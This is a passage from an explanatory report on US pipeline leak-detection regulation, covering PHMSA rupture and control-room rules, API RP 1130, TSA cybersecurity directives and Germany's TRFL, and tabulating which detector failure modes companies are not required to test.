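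A test report should cite API RP 1130 by date, because the regulation calls the September 2007 text the third edition while Pipeline & Gas Journal calls it the first. eCFR's *What documents are incorporated by reference partly or wholly in this part?* still listed the 2007 text on 9 July 2026. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Periodic Standards Update II* (2025) brought in new editions of 19 other standards from 10 January 2026. Another 15 updates followed in April 2026, to take effect in January 2027 if nobody objected, and the list in Hainline, Olenchuk and Kim (2026), *PHMSA Issues Multiple Rulemakings to Update, Clarify, or Amend the Federal Pipeline*, does not include API RP 1130 either. Learned detectors were rare in pipeline control rooms in 2007, so a company that retrains one every month can't expect much guidance from the 2007 text.

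Shutdown rules are stricter for ruptures than for leaks. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2022) requires companies to treat an unexplained pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes as a possible rupture, unless they have documented an operational need for a higher figure. It also requires them to close the shut-off valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture on pipe at least six inches across that they installed or entirely replaced after 10 April 2023 in or near sensitive areas.

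The 30 minutes start when the company identifies the rupture, and each company writes its own criteria for doing so. Industry had asked for that freedom. In comments on the draft, the Liquid Pipeline Associations (2020) objected to a fixed definition based on a 10% change in flow or pressure. Their argument was fair, since normal flow changes on some lines would exceed 10% and cause needless shutdowns. But the 30 minutes would not start while a shift blamed its instruments, as one did for hours at Main Pass. A 20 m³/h leak, which is 2% of the example line's flow, would probably never count as a possible rupture.

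Gas pipelines have a parallel control-room rule, Section 192.631. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) covers both this rule and the one for liquid pipelines.

### Which of the four failures companies must test

No federal rule names the four failures as a group, but parts of the control-room rule touch on each.

| Failure | What the rule requires | What a company can still leave untested |
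|---|---|---|
| Suppressed alerts | A monthly search for inhibited alarms | Whether a leak alarm reaches the shift operator and leads to a shutdown |
| False sensor data | A comparison of displays with field equipment after staff add, move or change equipment | Whether the detector finds a leak while a meter reads wrong |
| Stale telemetry | A monthly search for points that SCADA no longer polls or that hold manual values | Frozen, late or replayed readings that still look current |
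| Changed thresholds | A check of safety-related alarm limits at least once a year and whenever staff calibrate or change the instrument | Missing limits, approved limits that are too wide, and retraining |

A test for changed thresholds comes closest to being required, but the annual check confirms only that each limit has its approved value, so it would not have revealed the missing alarm at Main Pass. API RP 1130 adds requirements for the detector itself. *4 ways to improve leak detection per API RP 1175*, from Atmos International, reports that some regulators pay particular attention to RP 1130's sections on field instruments, communication errors and the way SCADA handles status information. Those sections are relevant to false and stale readings, but regulators' attention to them does not create a duty to run a freeze test or a replay test.

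The valve rules show that regulators can require realistic drills. A company that relies on manually operated valves for rupture protection must pick one at random each year and show, under simulated worst-case conditions, that staff can close it within the 30-minute limit. No similar requirement exists for leak alarms. After the San Pedro Bay oil spill, the NTSB (2024) listed the operators' incorrect response to leak alarms among its safety issues, but its two recommendations to PHMSA concerned drug testing and safety management systems.

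Companies must keep records of required tests for at least two years or until the next test, whichever is longer.

A different agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), sets cybersecurity rules. It began issuing directives for critical pipelines after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. The directives require designated companies to separate operational technology from business networks, control access, watch for intruders and practice their response plans. TSA has renewed them roughly once a year and proposed permanent rules in 2024, so a company has to confirm which version applies. These measures make tampering harder, but they don't show whether the detector would find a leak if an intruder got through, and they don't address meter drift.

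The pending US changes won't fill these gaps. According to Hainline and colleagues, PHMSA proposed in April 2026 to give companies 90 days instead of 14 to make rupture valves operational on new or replaced pipe, and to cut required valve inspections from two a year to one. Congress had not passed a law reauthorising PHMSA by July 2026. Portuondo (2026), in *Pipeline safety talks face new hurdle as Fitzpatrick draws red line*, reports that a Pennsylvania congressman threatened to oppose the bill unless it included his proposals, among them multimillion-dollar penalties for companies that fail to address or report leaks. Such penalties might make managers more willing to stop a line, but they wouldn't establish a method for testing detectors.

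Germany's technical rules for long-distance pipelines, known as TRFL, are more prescriptive. They call for two independent methods of continuous leak detection during steady flow, at least one of which must also work while flow and pressure are changing. They also set separate requirements for detecting leaks in a stopped line, finding slow leaks and locating a leak quickly. A US company can comply with a single method that it judges effective. The German rules make it harder to overlook an operating state, but two calculation methods can still use readings from the same meters.
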